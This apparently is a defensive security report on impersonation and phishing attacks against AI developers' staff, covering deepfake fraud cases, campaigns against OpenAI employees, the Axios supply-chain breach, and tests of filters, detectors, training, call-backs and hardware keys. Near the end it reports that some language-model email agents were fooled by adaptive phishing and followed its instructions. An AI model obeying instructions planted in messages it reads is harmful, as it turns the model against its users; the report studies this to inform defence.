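Warnings clearly helped, but even after the strongest one, six people in 20 read out a password. Of the 116 people who did not give up the password, 48 stalled, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email. This worked well against the AI caller, which usually ended the call.

Afterwards, 82% of the participants said they had recognised the caller as AI, either at once or after a few exchanges. Some of that is probably hindsight, since the researchers asked only after revealing that it was AI. But the system did have obvious faults. It often paused for about two seconds before replying, and it interrupted people who were spelling things out. If even half of the participants who said this were right, many people gave secrets to a caller they knew was a machine. People who rated the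 voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to have disclosed something, but people who found it unconvincing often did too.

Real employees would probably do better than the participants, who had no real employer to harm, were protecting made-up secrets, and were paid to answer callers helpfully. A stolen password would also be of little use at a company that requires a hardware key. But current systems respond faster and speak more naturally than one from early 2024, and even then each attempt cost only about 39 cents.

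### How Arup lost HK$200 million

Arup's case reached the Hong Kong police on 29 January 2024. It had begun with a message to a finance employee in the Hong Kong office that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The Hong Kong government described the message as a phishing email inviting the employee to a video conference about confidential transactions, while *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* (2024), a warning from Macau's Judiciary Police, refers to a text message. The employee was suspicious at first, according to ThePrint's *Hong Kong*, which relayed a CNN report.

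The meeting removed those doubts. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the employee was invited to an "encrypted trading meeting" with four to six other people. On the screen, the employee saw what appeared to be the finance chief and other colleagues. Kong reported from the police briefing, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, that everyone in the meeting except the victim was fake. The employee then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million and averaging more than US$1.5 million each. The fraud was discovered only when the employee later contacted the company's head office.

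Hong Kong's acting senior superintendent, Baron Chan, told reporters that the videos were recorded beforehand and involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The criminals had made them from video and audio of the executives on YouTube. The Hong Kong government's statement from June 2024 also refers to a "pre-recorded video conference". Many retellings give the impression that the criminals faked the executives' faces live.

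The thieves could do this without particularly advanced technology, as long as a junior employee listened to senior people and asked them nothing. One unexpected question to the finance chief would probably have exposed the recording. Live face swaps now make such a question less likely to expose a fake, but a call back to the head office would still have exposed this fraud.

Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. The thieves took money without needing to log in, so the case is much less relevant to the theft of model weights than its fame suggests. But it shows that a fake meeting can persuade an employee to use their authority, which at an AI developer might mean approving someone else's access request.

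### Attacks aimed at access

In autumn 2024, attackers trying to steal credentials sent dozens of employees at the cloud-security company Wiz a voice message that seemed to come from their chief executive, Assaf Rappaport. Rappaport told a TechCrunch conference that October that the attempt failed because the attackers had cloned his voice from a conference talk. He is nervous on stage and sounds different there, and his staff knew his everyday voice. Listeners in most experiments did not know the speaker's voice this well.

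An earlier attack on Retool, an American software company, succeeded. In August 2023, an employee followed a link in a text message and entered login details, including a one-time code, on a fake page. A caller then posed as a member of the company's IT team and got the employee to read out another code. The attackers used it to get into Retool's internal systems and take over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency business. Retool said the caller had used AI to imitate a real colleague's voice, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The caller also knew the office layout and some internal procedures, which may have mattered just as much. A hardware key would have blocked this method of attack.

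North Korean groups use fake video meetings to trick people into installing malware. In June 2025 the security firm Huntress described an attack on an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation, who joined a video call with what looked like several of the foundation's senior leaders. The employee's microphone didn't work, and the others suggested installing an extension to fix it, which was malware. Huntress attributed the attack to the North Korean group BlueNoroff and described the people on the call as deepfakes. A company that lets only approved software run on its machines can block this kind of attack even if the employee believes the meeting is real.

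How often these groups use deepfakes is uncertain. In October 2025 another security firm, Kaspersky, found that some of BlueNoroff's fake meetings showed genuine webcam footage, which the group had secretly recorded while deceiving earlier victims. Google's Mandiant unit investigated a similar attack in early 2026. The victim reported seeing a deepfake of another company's chief executive, but Mandiant could not find forensic evidence to confirm that AI was involved. Deepfake attacks are hard to count from victims' reports, because a person who sees a familiar face in a fake meeting can't tell how the attackers produced it.

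The same doubt applies to the largest recent campaign. *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (Cohen, 2026) reported that attackers had targeted Point72, Millennium, Two Sigma and Citadel within a few days of each other, trying to extract sensitive information by phone. *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, 2026) also lists several private equity firms as targets. These companies are wealthy and have every reason to spend heavily on security, so they are a better comparison for an AI developer than most fraud victims are.

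None of the four firms is known to have lost anything. According to 赵's *黑客浪潮袭击华尔街*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, Point72 told investors that early signs pointed to no loss of client information, though it was still reviewing the incident. Two Sigma said it had seen no effect on its data or systems. Vinod Paul, an executive at a company that sells security services to hedge funds, said that attackers listen in on calls and then copy a speaker's voice, tone and phrasing. He also said that attackers who could once go after 50 targets in a campaign can now go after 1,000. Paul was describing what attackers can do in general, and nobody has published a recording of these calls, so the callers may have used cloned voices or been ordinary impostors with good scripts.

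赵's article also mentions a June 2026 report from Google's security arm about a wave of attacks on law firms and other professional services companies. The attackers used voice phishing, and in some cases they came to the office in person, posing as IT staff.

### Attempts that employees stopped

Three companies have described failed impersonations of their chief executives in 2024, and in each case an employee became suspicious before handing anything over.

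- At Ferrari, an executive received messages and then a call about a secret acquisition, in a good imitation of Benedetto Vigna's voice and southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.
- At the advertising group WPP, fraudsters set up an online meeting with a cloned voice and YouTube footage, and posed as the chief executive, Mark Read, in the chat window. WPP credited the vigilance of the executive they had targeted. It did not say what had aroused suspicion, but Read's warning to colleagues told them to watch for talk of secret deals.
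- At LastPass, which makes a password manager, an employee got calls, texts and a voicemail in the cloned voice of Karim Toubba. They came through WhatsApp, which the company didn't use for such things, and they were oddly urgent, so the employee ignored them and told the security team.

The Ferrari executive also reportedly noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice. Otherwise, these attempts failed because the attackers lacked ordinary knowledge a real colleague would have, such as what the boss had been reading or which app people at the company use, and the quality of the fakes had little to do with it.

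### What the cases share, and what the record leaves out

Most of these attackers impersonated someone senior, and Retool's caller claimed the authority of the IT department. Executives are convenient to imitate because their talks and interviews provide plenty of recordings, and because employees are used to doing what they ask without much explanation. Leaders and well-known researchers at AI developers have also spoken for many hours on podcasts and at conferences. The attackers often made first contact through a personal messaging app or a text message, which bypassed the company's filters, and their requests tended to be secret or urgent.

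If attackers usually fail because they know too little about the company, better voices may help them less than people expect. Fake voices already fool strangers about half the time, and in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment even a recognisably artificial caller obtained passwords. An AI agent with access to a company's leaked emails, or a few weeks of messages from one stolen account, could find out which book the boss had recommended. Calling back would still help, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.

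The public cases can't show how often these attacks succeed, because they aren't a representative sample. Arup's loss was too large to keep quiet, and the police were involved. Companies willingly discuss attempts their staff stopped, especially if, like Wiz and LastPass, they sell security products. Small losses and undetected break-ins mostly go unreported. This bias is worst for attacks aimed at access, because companies eventually notice missing money, while a thief with a working login has reason to hide. Even a company that finds the intruder may never learn that the break-in started with a phone call.

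The record can also overstate how often voices were cloned. Few people record their work calls, so the only evidence of cloning is often the victim's memory, and it is less embarrassing to have been fooled by a perfect imitation than by a confident stranger.

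## Have people at AI developers been targeted, and with what result?

Attackers have targeted employees of AI developers. In the best-documented attempt, in May 2024, a group probably based in China emailed malware to a small number of OpenAI employees. OpenAI says its security systems kept the emails out of their work accounts. Attackers have also targeted people and companies that developers deal with or depend on, and one of those deceptions led to malicious code running inside OpenAI. The biggest campaigns by volume only use the names of OpenAI or Anthropic to fool customers, so they are little evidence of how secure the developers are.

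### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes emails from a group that researchers call by that name. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help, and their attachment would have displayed a list of plausible error messages while installing malware in the background. The group could then have controlled the computer, taken screenshots and stolen data.

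This was a sensible disguise, because a company with that many users gets plenty of genuine complaints. The sender also wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel", according to the May 2024 *Security Brief* from Proofpoint, which sells email security. If a recipient had passed the message on, an engineer would have received it from a colleague.

OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source whose security team had seen the emails. It contacted the employees and found that existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached corporate accounts. But the group had also written to personal accounts, and OpenAI doesn't say what happened to those emails. In its summary, OpenAI says the emails never reached "employee inboxes", which could include personal ones, but a company's filters don't normally cover private email. OpenAI describes the attempts as failed, so presumably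 it found no infected machines. A company can reduce this risk by letting only computers it manages connect to its internal systems, so that malware on a home computer doesn't get access to them.

Proofpoint reported that the campaign appeared to target fewer than ten people, all with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. OpenAI and Proofpoint were almost certainly describing the same campaign, because the group, month, malware and attachment name all match, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email. The two reports therefore count as one known attack on a developer's staff.

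Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 that the American government was working to limit Chinese access to the technology. But Proofpoint first saw the malicious files that same day, so the group can hardly have planned the campaign in response to the article, though it may have been reacting to the policy. The attribution to China is also uncertain. Proofpoint relied on traces of Chinese in earlier campaigns and on the history of the malware, while OpenAI relied on an assessment from its source. China's government has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*).

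These emails were not very hard to stop. Proofpoint said that neither the malware nor the method was technically sophisticated, and one of the files was nearly identical to a sample that Cisco's researchers had published the previous November. Filters are good at recognising such malware, but they have much less to detect when the first email contains only a polite invitation.

Attackers may also have targeted staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI without it being publicly reported. Companies have little reason to publicise emails that their filters stopped, and OpenAI took about five months to describe the ones sent to its employees.

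### Impostors writing to AI policy experts

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a China-aligned group it calls TA419, whose approaches began with polite invitations. The group has tried to steal logins from American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026). In February 2026 it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model, according to *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* (Woollacott, 2026). From July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist.

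There is no sign that the group got into the Anthropic employee's account. It needed only a name that the analyst would take seriously.

The July emails asked experts to join an invented advisory committee or help with a Senate report. Only people who replied got a link to a fake login page. That page passed everything on to Microsoft's real login system as the victim typed, so the group could capture the session token as well as the password and one-time code. Ordinary two-step login would not have stopped this. Proofpoint recommended passkeys, which, like hardware keys, work only on the genuine site. It also advised experts to verify unexpected approaches through a separate channel.

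At least one target, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre, checked who had written to him. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that an invitation that seemed to come from Parker struck him as "slightly, nebulously off", so he asked others in the field and found that the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message. Proofpoint said there were fewer than ten targets and declined to name them. The news coverage doesn't identify anyone whose login was stolen.

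Proofpoint told Reuters that the choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) omits the word "alone", which makes it sound as if Proofpoint had ruled out theft.

Policy analysts correspond with people at AI developers, though they have no access to model weights. An attacker who stole an analyst's mailbox could gain the inside knowledge that the impostors in the fraud cases lacked. The campaign could therefore help someone prepare an attack on a developer, but there is no evidence that TA419 intended this.

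### How a fake meeting led to malicious code inside OpenAI

In March 2026, attackers deceived Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, a free software component that other programs use to exchange data over the internet. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Axios had nearly 100 million downloads a week and attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes Saayman's account. About two weeks before the attack became public, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace. It had the company's branding and what he later presumed were fake profiles of its staff and of other software maintainers. He then joined a video meeting, apparently with several people, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which was malware that gave the attackers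 control of his machine.

The attackers used Saayman's credentials to publish two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March. When users posted warnings, the attackers used his account to delete them. Another contributor then contacted npm, the service that distributes Axios, and npm removed both versions about three hours after the first appeared.

By then, an automated process that prepares OpenAI's Mac apps had downloaded and run one of them, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to a signing certificate, which Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made malware look like an official OpenAI app. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the malware probably hadn't copied the certificate, but replaced it anyway and told Mac users to update their apps. It found no evidence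 that anyone had accessed user data or intellectual property, or altered its software.

The attack did not depend on deceiving anyone at OpenAI, so training its staff to spot impostors would not have helped. OpenAI blamed how it had set up the process, which did not require an exact version of the component or a minimum wait before using new releases. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious version, which was online for three hours.

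OpenAI probably wasn't the intended victim. The Hacker News quotes security researcher Taylor Monahan as saying that these attackers have historically targeted cryptocurrency founders, investors and public figures. But a group that wanted to break into an AI developer could deliberately use the same route, and many of the maintainers it would need to fool are volunteers with no security team.

Other supplier breaches may not have involved deception. In May 2026 malware in another shared component reached two OpenAI employees' computers and copied some credentials from code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) doesn't mention anyone being deceived. OpenAI had been introducing new protections since the Axios incident, but those two computers didn't have them yet.

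Thieves also stole data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, doesn't say how they got in. The stolen material reportedly included identity documents and biometric data from the experts Mercor hires, and internal data that could help someone impersonate them. Any developer that checks a contractor's identity by face or personal details should therefore treat those details as public and rely on something the thieves can't copy, such as a hardware key issued in advance.

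### Scams that use the developers' names

In April 2026 scammers sent fake notices about Claude accounts to people at more than 2,000 organisations over three days. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) says the emails accused recipients of breaking Claude's usage rules and directed them to an appeal. The final page was offline when Microsoft examined it, but Microsoft believes it would have captured Microsoft logins. Another campaign used fake ChatGPT payment notices to collect card details and sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day. Microsoft says neither campaign involved a breach of the companies named in the emails.

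By autumn, scammers were also advertising fake events. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites*, from November 2026, describes web pages that offered free subscriptions to anyone who logged in with a Microsoft or Google account, which let the attackers capture the login. Push Security, the firm that found the pages, did not know how people were being led to them.

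These scams target customers, and an Anthropic employee is very unlikely to fall for a fake notice from Anthropic. Fake downloads are a greater danger to developers' staff. Within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing a new model in April, someone put up a fake download page that installed password-stealing malware. The page soon ranked first in Bing searches for the model's weights. People who work on AI have good reasons to try a rival's model the day it appears. Their employers can protect them by testing new downloads on isolated machines that hold no credentials.

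### Did the attackers use AI?

None of the public accounts proves that AI produced the text, voice or video in any of these deceptions.

| Case | AI-made text, voice or video | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff | Text suspected | The group used ChatGPT for other phishing work |
| TA419's emails to policy experts | None reported | News reports describe emails in false names and do not mention AI |
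| Deception of the Axios maintainer | Images or video suspected | Saayman said the attackers had "cloned" a founder's likeness |
| TanStack and Mercor breaches | None reported | The accounts do not describe any deception |
| Fake notices, events and downloads | None reported | Microsoft describes long-established methods with an AI theme |

While investigating SweetSpecter, OpenAI found and banned ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. Their users had asked for topics that would interest government employees, variations on a recruitment message, and help with code and software weaknesses. OpenAI concluded that its models had not given them abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere. It published no evidence that ChatGPT had written the emails sent to its staff.

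OpenAI could see these requests only because the group used its product. An attacker running an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such record, and a well-written email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. "None reported" is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

Assured (2026) calls the founder's likeness in the Saayman case a deepfake, but Saayman's own account of the "likeness" would also fit copied photographs and a copied profile. The people he saw may not have been AI-generated either, because similar North Korean operations have used real webcam footage of earlier victims in their fake meetings.

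Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a group consistent with Russian state espionage that used AI to automate much of its work, including phishing. It targeted European governments, defence organisations and people connected to American foreign policy. AI developers hold secrets that are at least as attractive to spies, so someone has probably tried the same methods on their staff.

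### How often do such attempts succeed?

The public cases don't show how often these attacks succeed, because they rarely include both the number of people targeted and what happened to each of them. SweetSpecter's campaign comes closest, with fewer than ten targets and no known infections. But OpenAI's filters blocked the emails sent to work accounts, so we can't tell whether employees would have opened the attachment. For TA419's targets, the only outcome described publicly is that Engler wasn't fooled.

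Slightly more is known about the software maintainers. After Saayman described his experience, others said that similar impostors had approached them. The Hacker News names six, none of whom was fooled. One, Pelle Wessman, refused to install a program and then to run a command, after which the attackers deleted the conversation. Another, Jean Burellier, declined the supposed update and suggested another time for the call, and the attackers removed him from their workspace.

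Including Saayman, the attackers succeeded against one of seven people, or 14%. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 51%. That interval assumes a random sample, which the seven are not, because here too people are more willing to describe the attempts they stopped. The attackers may also have approached many others who ignored them. Socket, a security company, said its own engineers were among the targets, but the published accounts don't include the number.

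Attacks also take a long time to become public. TA419 had been active for about a year and a half before anyone published a report on it, and the impersonation of the Anthropic employee became public after eight months. If other attempts take as long, many from 2026 are not yet public.

Better figures would have to come from the developers. They could publish, without helping attackers, how many targeted messages their staff receive each year, how many get past the filters and how many lead an employee to do what the sender wanted.

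## Do filters, training and call-backs stop impersonation?

Each of these defences stops some impersonation, but only a call-back works just as well when the imitation is perfect. Email filters built on language models catch nearly all phishing in some tests, but those tests don't show that the filters would let legitimate mail through. Training lowered the click rate by less than two percentage points in a trial of nearly 20,000 healthcare staff. In a call-back, the employee contacts the supposed sender on a number already on file. Its main weakness is that busy people skip it.

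### Filters that read email

Heiding and colleagues tested language models at detecting phishing emails as well as writing them. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones, asked how likely each was to be suspicious, and counted any answer above 50% as a flag. Claude flagged 353 of the phishing emails and none of the genuine ones. The abstract reports a detection accuracy of 97.25% with no false positives, but that percentage covers only the phishing emails.

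| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 18 | 11% | 0% |
| AI-written, sent to the volunteers | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 18% | 100% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |
| Everyday phishing from public databases | 53 | 69% | 81% |

All ten of Claude's misses were everyday phishing, which should have been the easiest kind to catch. Claude flagged all 301 AI-written emails, but one tool wrote them all from one set of instructions, so they were less varied than one might expect of 301 emails. Claude also often cited the sender's address as suspicious. A message from a colleague's hijacked account would come from a genuine address, so companies also need to watch for unusual logins to staff mailboxes.

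The 18 genuine emails are the bigger weakness. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of getting through 18 genuine emails without a mistake is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. That chance is still 5% when *p* is about 15%:

(1 − 0.153)¹⁸ ≈ 0.05

So the filter could be anything from excellent to unusable. At a company that receives 100,000 genuine emails a day, a false-positive rate of 1% would block 1,000 of them, and 15% would block 15,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, the test would have needed about 3,000 genuine emails, with none misclassified.

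Targeted attacks are also rare, which makes most flags wrong. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) sets out the standard formula for the share of flags that are right, where π is the share of items that are fake, TPR the share of fakes that the detector flags, and FPR its false-positive rate:

share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose ten of the day's 100,000 emails are spear phishing, and the filter catches 97.25% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. Only about 1% of the emails it flags would be attacks. Staff who have to release about 100 genuine messages for every attack will soon release messages without looking. A filter with that error rate could still add a warning or disable links, which does less harm than holding the message when the filter is wrong. Cost is not much of an obstacle. Heiding and colleagues put screening at $3 to $9 per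 1,000 emails, or at most $900 a day for this company.

Tests with newer models have the same problem. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems on 1,500 emails, about half of them genuine. The best was Jev 1.13, a model that returns a label and a confidence value instead of text. It caught 98% of the phishing, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 290 of the 760 genuine emails, or 38%. The test was unusually hard because the systems saw only the sender, the subject line and a few measurements such as length and spelling errors, not the message itself. It is therefore a poor guide to what a good model could do with the full text.

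A company that tests its filter only on old phishing emails will overestimate how well the filter works, because those emails are now too easy. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six 2026 models as email assistants that could report a message, ignore it, reply or follow a link. All six safely handled every phishing email from the public collections. When another model wrote new emails and adapted them to each assistant's responses, four of the six began to miss many of them.

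A company's email filter also covers only the company's email. The group that targeted OpenAI's staff wrote to personal accounts as well, the impostor at LastPass used WhatsApp, and the attackers who deceived the Axios maintainer invited him to their own Slack workspace. Reading employees' private messages would be intrusive and often illegal. A developer can instead require requests for access to come through a company system, so that any such request on WhatsApp is suspicious however well it is written.

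### Detectors for cloned voices and faces

Software that detects synthetic speech does better than people under good conditions. In Müller and Choong's listening game, their own detector judged 94.5% of clips correctly, compared with 68.7% for the players, although its accuracy fell to about 84% on the kind of speech model that now dominates freely available software. They had trained the detector partly on public collections, and the game's clips also came from public collections, so it may be less accurate against an unfamiliar system.

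Detection is harder on real calls, partly because phones and meeting software compress the sound. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note that detectors are usually tested on uncompressed audio. They found more errors as compression increased, and with some methods compression mainly made genuine speakers look fake. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a standard detector's error rate on real-world recordings rose from about 8% to 11% under moderate compression and 25% under heavy compression, so detectors lose little accuracy when the connection is good.

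New voice systems are a more lasting difficulty for detectors. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) says the hardest problem in the field is detecting speech generated by methods the detector wasn't trained on, even when that speech isn't very good. *SENTRY* (2026) says most detection happens after the call, when the employee may already have done what the caller asked.

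Video detectors have fared worse. Shykula and colleagues tested nine on the recent AI clips that volunteers had found difficult. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so guessing would score 50%. The nine scored between 76% and 94% on an earlier collection and between 44% and 70% on the new clips. For two of the detectors, the researchers compared scores on clips from commercial and freely downloadable generators, and both did much worse on the commercial clips. However, all nine were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, while the new clips were generated from scratch. A company that kept retraining its detector would probably get better results.

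Paid detectors don't solve the problem either. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that circulated in 2024. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on real political deepfakes and found that paid tools beat free ones, but that simple edits to a file could defeat any of them.

On a live call, software can check for a face swap by asking the person to move, which it can't do with a recording. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, a system that combined a detector with random requests wrongly accepted two of 72 face-swapped sessions and rejected four of 36 genuine ones. Those rates are rough because the test involved only six people and two face-swapping tools. Covering part of the face with a hand, which is often advised, exposed one of the tools less well than sitting still did. The paper recommends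 using a random mix of movements and testing again whenever the tools change.

Even a good detector can't reliably identify fake calls on its own, because they are rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of fakes with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1% of items are fake, about 48% of its flags are correct. If one call in 1,000 is fake, the share drops to about 8%. A flag is then enough to justify a call-back, but it is weak grounds for accusing the caller of impersonation. The detector also misses 10% of fakes, so the absence of a flag is no reason to skip the call-back.

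### What training achieves

Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, measured the effect at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. During 2023 its 19,789 employees received eight such emails, no more than one a month, drawn from ten messages. A random fifth of the staff, the control group, saw only an error page when they clicked. The rest got one of four lessons, each either static or interactive, and either general or about that email.

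Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for the choice of message and other factors, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. The effect is real but much smaller than the differences between messages. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, and almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. How recently they had taken the compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference.

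More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who hadn't, but they may already have been more careful.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger effect. Over a twelve-month programme, the share of employees who fell for a simulated attack dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then settled at about 4.2%, which the study reports as a 52% reduction. But this figure compares the same workforce at different times, so differences between the messages can also affect it. If UC San Diego Health had sent the holiday notice first and the password notice last, its click rate would have fallen from 31% to 2% without any training. The study's correction for such effects was, by its own account, incomplete.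 Some of its emails also arrived while employees were away, which may have lowered the number who fell for them.

Laboratory studies also tend to find larger benefits from training. Ho and colleagues note that volunteers in one such study spent 15 minutes on the training, far longer than almost any hospital employee did. The benefit fades over time. In the earlier research they review, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their pre-training level after four or five months, and in one study after one month.

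Training can make employees more likely to fall for phishing. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month trial at a large company, 801 employees who were offered a voluntary lesson after clicking fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without lessons. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated campaigns. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the lesson still seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, possibly because nothing bad happened after the first click. Lessons that explained how to report a message largely removed the effect.

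The same records also show how many people entered their credentials, which is rarely measured. About 3% of recipients did so in campaigns with a fake login page, while the click rate across all campaigns was 12%.

Reporting may be the best thing to train employees to do. About 5.6% of the university's staff reported a typical simulated email. If 20 people receive the same message and each independently has that chance of reporting it, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. A security team that acts quickly can then delete the other copies. This works less well when an AI agent writes a different email to each person, so the team also needs to search for messages that share a sender or a link.

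Timing also seems to matter. In the experiment with an AI phone caller, the strongest warning cut the share of people who gave away a secret by more than 40 percentage points. This effect is far larger than any found in a workplace trial, probably because participants had just read the warning and knew exactly what to protect. A reminder on the screen where an employee approves access or resets a login could have some of the same benefit.

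### Calling back on a known number

A call-back lets the employee choose the channel. After an unexpected request, the employee ends the conversation, looks up the supposed sender in the company's own directory, and calls to ask whether the request was real. An impostor may control the name on the screen, the voice and the face, but the new call goes to the real person's phone. A better clone therefore doesn't help the impostor get past a call-back, though it can help against filters, detectors and employees trained to recognize fake voices.

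Call-backs do not seem to have been tested in trials as training has, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Contacting head office exposed the fraud at Arup, but too late to stop it, and a policy expert exposed an impostor by asking others in his field. Heiding and colleagues tested language models whose advice included confirming suspicious requests through a second channel.

Checking a request through a second channel fails if the attacker controls that channel too. An employee who calls the number in the email signature may reach the impostor, and a reply in the company chat proves little if someone has taken over the colleague's account. The number has to come from a directory that nobody can change with an informal request. The same applies to the identity checks help desks make before resetting a login.

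Call-backs also take time. If a developer's staff make 100 sensitive requests a day and each call-back occupies two people for five minutes, the total is about 17 hours of work a day, or two full-time jobs. A developer could easily staff that, but it couldn't check every email this way, so the rule has to be limited to a short list of actions, such as granting access, resetting a login, installing software from outside and moving money. The delay may bother people more than the extra work, especially when the colleague who has to confirm is asleep in another time zone. Naming a deputy who can confirm requests removes the most common excuse for going ahead without an answer.

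Attackers try to create the conditions in which people skip checks, so if staff skip one call-back in ten, the successful attacks will be concentrated among the requests they didn't verify. Hydari and colleagues cite research showing that multitasking severely impairs people's ability to spot phishing, and that appeals to authority and urgency can make them more likely to comply. Bhatti and colleagues similarly argue that pressure and lack of time during scam calls leave little room for careful thought.

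Exempting senior people from call-backs is worse, because attackers imitate executives most often. Leaders can help by telling staff to call them back and by thanking those who do. Two-person approval is safer still if the software enforces it, because a hurried employee then can't skip it.

### Do stronger models give the developer a lasting advantage?

An AI developer can screen its email with better models than a weaker agent can use to write phishing emails. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the results depended more on the defending model than on the attack. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every phishing email, including those adapted to the other five models, while Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5 missed many and sometimes followed their instructions. Of nine further models, five resisted well and four did badly.

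General ability doesn't explain the pattern very well, though. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, did better than GPT-5.4. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged every AI-written email, while GPT-4o, a model of the same generation, flagged fewer than one in five. Sonnet 5 also faced emails written by an older Claude model, whose style may have been easier for it to recognise. The reported rates suggest that each batch had only about a dozen phishing emails, so missing none in six batches is still consistent with a true miss rate of about 4%.

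How well a model filters email also depends on the instructions a company gives it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that email agents could fail more than 97% of the time under badly chosen instructions. A developer therefore can't assume its newest model makes a good filter, and has to test the exact set-up it uses.

The developer's more durable advantage is its access to past correspondence and project records. The emails that Tan and colleagues' models missed most often tended to look like part of ongoing work, while open appeals to authority and urgency were easier to catch. The models saw each email on its own, so they couldn't check whether that work existed, but a filter that could search the developer's records could. An outside agent would struggle to obtain the same information unless it had already got into someone's mailbox.

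However, a polite first invitation, like those that AI policy experts received, may contain no evidence of deception for even the most capable model to find. The attacking agent only has to fool a person, and people aren't improving as fast as models. Once a weaker agent can write a convincing email or hold a convincing phone conversation, a more capable defending model helps only if it screens the employee's messages and calls, which it usually doesn't do on a private phone.

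An agent can also test its messages against any publicly available model and keep trying after many failures. The developer can make this testing less useful by keeping its filter's version and instructions private and by not telling outside senders which messages it blocked. Unlike the attacker, the developer also has to keep false positives low enough for people to get their work done.

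## How do hardware keys defeat phishing?

A hardware key proves an employee's identity with a signature that works only on the genuine site. An employee fooled by a fake login page can still type a password into it, but can't give it that signature. In the best-documented attack on a company that required keys, three employees gave away their passwords, but the attackers still couldn't log in. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say they use hardware keys, though only Google has said it requires every employee to use one.

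### Registration and login

Browsers, websites and the makers of keys all follow one standard. Its current version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). (W3C is the body that sets technical standards for the web.)

An employee registers the device once with each site:

1. The employee signs in some other approved way, and the site asks the device to create a credential.
2. The device generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key can sign a message. The public key can only check such a signature, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.
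3. The device keeps the private key, along with the name of the site, and sends the public key to the site. The site saves it with the employee's account.

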